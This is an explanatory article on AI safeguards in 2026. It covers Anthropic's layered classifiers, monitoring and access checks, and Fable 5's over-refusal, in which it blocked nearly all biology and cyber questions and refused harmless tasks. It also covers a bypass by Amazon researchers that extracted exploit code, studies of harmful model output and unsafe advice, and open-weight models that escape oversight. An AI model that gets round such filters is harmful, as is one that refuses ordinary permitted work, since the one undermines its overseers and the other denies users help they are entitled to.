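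The model's abilities in biology are also growing. In an exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), teams had 16 hours to work on a research problem. One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

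Anthropic decided that these results did not require its next level of biological precautions. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that nobody outside the company knows what results would. The criticism is fair, because safeguards can't reliably keep pace with capability if it is unclear when they must become stricter.

### How the safeguards work

Anthropic uses several safeguards together because each one sometimes fails. Suppose that three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in ten, independently of one another. The share that gets past all three is

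0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. In practice, a request that is disguised well enough to fool one safeguard is more likely to fool the others too, so the real share would be higher.

A model trained to decline dangerous requests tends to refuse some harmless ones that resemble them. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview wrongly refused 0.06 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 0.71 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.6, but it also responded acceptably to slightly fewer of the harmful ones (97.8 per cent, compared with 99.3). On a set of cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

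Developers can teach or tell a model to do things other than refuse. For example, the instruction to be accurate that weakened GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories mostly changed what the model wrote rather than whether it answered.

**Filters.** Smaller AI models, called classifiers, check what the user asks and what the main model writes. The less capable models to which Anthropic usually passes Fable 5.2's flagged requests are Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The classifiers for cybersecurity sort requests into four groups, which Anthropic described in July 2026 for the earlier Fable 5:

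| Kind of request | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing software that locks a victim's files for ransom | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's systems to test its defences | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, or installing repairs | Allow |

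The third group exists because a classifier makes mistakes near any boundary. To catch nearly all high-risk requests, Anthropic has to set the boundary where the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

**Monitoring.** Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default and looks for patterns of misuse. Monitoring detects misuse only after the model has answered, so it can end an attack but not prevent its first steps. It also reduces customers' privacy somewhat, which matters to a bank or hospital that has promised not to share its records. Some of these customers are exempt for now, and Anthropic is developing a system to monitor conversations stored on the customer's own computers.

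A security tester and a criminal hacker may ask for the same program, but only the tester has the system owner's permission. No filter can reliably distinguish them by the request alone, so Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and checks who the applicants are. This disadvantages people who have a good reason to use the model but can't easily prove it, such as a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project and may have no organisation to apply through.

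### What the filters cost legitimate users

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Its assessments had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of questions about biology and cybersecurity. The model also refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical work. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, wrote that the model refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and another researcher reported that a request to "write secure code" triggered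 the filters.

Even a less strict filter can inconvenience many innocent people, because very few users are dangerous. If one biology question in 10,000 came from somebody planning an attack, a filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless questions would flag about 100 of them for every question from an attacker. That may still be sensible if the attacker could cause a catastrophe and the innocent people only get an answer from a slightly weaker model.

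On 7 August Anthropic introduced a more precise biology filter, after rewriting the rules for what it should block, consulting experts and retraining it on new examples. In the company's tests, the new filter sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained of little use to professional biologists.

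That last restriction is hard to relax because ordinary medical research can involve dangerous materials. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic had a filter ready when it released Fable 5, so in that sense the safeguards kept pace with the model's abilities. But the first filter was crude, and a more precise one took another two months. During that time, legitimate users bore most of the burden.

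### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted foreigners' access to it. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

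Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. If the claim is right, a successful bypass is weak evidence of danger without a comparison to what people can get elsewhere.

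Anthropic then trained another filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. This figure applies only to one known technique, and the company doubts that any model can be completely secure against such methods. The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Anthropic reports that a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. Another part of the government, the Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, reported in October 2026 on a test of four chatbots.

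### What models write when safeguards fail

In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what models produce when their safeguards fail, whereas most safety tests count how often a model complies with a harmful request. They gave 23 models tasks that resembled routine technical work but led the models to write harmful text, and collected more than 80,000 examples in 15 categories, such as fraud, harassment and cyberattacks.

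They scored each model on severity and range. Severity combines two automatic judgements:

severity = 0.5 × (grade for harmfulness) + 0.5 × (share of comparisons won)

For the second part, GPT-4o-mini compared texts from different models and picked the more harmful one. The range score averages how varied the wording, meaning and topics are.

Models rated higher on Arena tended to produce a wider range of harmful text. The correlation was 0.55, and one this strong would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The correlation between a model's rating and the severity of its harmful text was 0.35, which would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that both range and severity increase with capability, but their results properly support only the increase in range.

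The comparison within one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, is also mixed:

| Parameters | Severity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 27 billion | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 35 billion, with 3 billion used for each token | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 122 billion, with 10 billion used for each token | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The smallest of these models scored much lower than the others, but severity did not rise further above 27 billion parameters. The two largest models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so they may not be much more capable than the 27-billion-parameter model.

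The method may also have exaggerated the trend toward a wider range. The models had instructions to vary their examples and include difficult cases, and a better model follows such instructions better. It would probably also produce a wider range of recipes if asked for those. The finding is still a concern, since a criminal could give the same instructions. But nobody tested whether the texts would work, and a detailed plan for a fraud can still be wrong.

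Models also differed in which harmful tasks they did best. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 for helping people get round other models' safeguards but only 0.35 for copyright violations. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising text. An average safety score would hide these differences, and a developer who relied on that average might strengthen the wrong filter.

### Advice that is dangerous to follow

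*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who ask for help in good faith. It uses 400 messages written from reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. Each sender faces an obstacle that the message only hints at. For example, a chatbot might tell someone without citizenship to go to the police, who could then detain them.

Another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 15 models' replies from 1 to 5 on whether the model had understood the writer's situation, whether the writer could act on the advice, and how safe that would be. The table shows five of the models. Higher scores are better in every column.

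| Model | Understanding | Feasible advice | Tone | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.38 | 1.57 | 2.13 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 2.92 | 3.87 | 2.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.08 |

Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow capability. Between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the capability score rose by 0.71 points while the safety score fell by 0.09. But they use "capability" in the economist Amartya Sen's sense, meaning what a person is really able to do. Their capability score rates how feasible the model's advice is, so it measures the user's options rather than the model's general ability.

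Their conclusion also fits the two Claude models better than it fits the whole set. The four models with the least feasible advice also gave the least safe advice, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on both. The published scores for all 15 models give a correlation of 0.92 between feasibility and safety, and it is still 0.65 without the four weakest models. Safety generally improved with feasibility, but slowly and from a low level, and even the best model scored only 3.08 out of 5 for safety.

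From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, the score for physical dangers, such as injury or arrest, rose by 0.75 points, while the score for social dangers, such as punishment by the writer's family or employer, rose by only 0.23. Physical danger may be easier for a model to recognise because it depends less on local customs.

The absolute scores may be a little harsh. The judge had the writer's full circumstances when it scored safety, while the model had only the message. A careful human adviser would also miss some of these obstacles, or would ask a question first. But people from the regions read 200 of the messages and recognised the situation in 94.5 per cent of them, so the hints were usually enough for someone with local knowledge.

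The models' tone adds to the danger. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.34 for tone but 2.86 for safety, while the weakest models' tone was almost as bad as their advice. A frightened person may take a warm, well-written reply as a sign that the model understands the risks.

### Can both results be true?

The two studies' findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. Ma and colleagues examined what a model can produce for someone who has bad intentions or who accidentally leads it in a harmful direction, while Iranmanesh and colleagues examined how it behaves by default towards people who want help. The same model can write more varied scams than its predecessor and also give a refugee slightly safer advice.

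Both results also fit the way Fable's safeguards work. Filters for biology and cybersecurity can withhold some of the most dangerous abilities, but they don't help someone who asks how to treat a burn or leave an employer. Those subjects are harmless, and refusing to discuss them would leave the person worse off. To give safer advice, a model must recognise which options the person has, so in this case more of that ability would reduce harm.

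Neither study measured actual harm, since neither followed people who used a harmful text or acted on bad advice. Both also relied heavily on AI models as judges. The studies are better evidence of differences between models than of how much damage any model does.

### Downloadable models

Most of Fable's safeguards work only because the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers avoids monitoring and can leave out any separate filters. Trained refusals come with the model, but the user can remove them with further training.

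Such models, often called open-weight models, are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

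Restricted access therefore provides only temporary protection. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026. If Epoch AI's gap applied to that model, a downloadable model would have matched it in cybersecurity by October or November. The delay helps if developers use it to repair software, but they have repaired flaws much more slowly than Claude found them.

The suspension in June illustrates the same limit. Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the same Chinese family as K3.1 Pro, was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5. Blocking an ability in Fable does little good if a determined attacker can get it from another model, and it still hinders people who use Fable for ordinary programming. Anthropic recognises this, and tries to block Fable only from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Under this policy, the filters should become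 looser as other models improve.

The gap is an average over many tests. A large model is also expensive to run, so few criminals will have a private copy of the best one. Downloadable models have benefits too. A hospital can use one without sending patients' records to another company, and independent researchers can study it in ways they can't study a closed model. A ban in one country would remove some of these benefits there, but it wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded or stop developers elsewhere.

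### Proposals to slow development

If safeguards need time to catch up, one remedy is to develop new abilities more slowly. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which models do much of the work of building their successors.

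This work has already sped up. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, which also investigated Claude's break-ins, that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to three times as fast. At 1.9 times the speed, 114 days of work takes 60. The people who test models and build filters would have to speed up as much to avoid falling further behind.

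In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, sets out his plan. The law would require leading AI companies to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

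A wait of this length would have been useful for Fable 5, since Anthropic needed about 60 days to produce a more precise biology filter. But Kimi K3.1 Pro lags the best closed models by about the same amount of time, so if only American companies had to wait, developers elsewhere could close much of the gap. They might not close all of it, because some of them learn from the leading models and would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly. The employees' letter calls for an international effort, which would avoid part of this problem but would be much harder to agree on than an American law.

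According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's call in September. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. The usual concern is that large companies can afford lawyers, assessments and outside testers more easily than new competitors can.

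The suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies would benefit from rules that kept others out. But it doesn't show that the rules would fail to reduce harm. Mandatory assessments could burden small companies most, while the waiting period would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks's case therefore depends largely on which companies the law would cover. It would be strong if the law applied to a start-up whose models were a year behind, but if the law applied only to frontier models, most of the burden would fall on the companies that asked for it.
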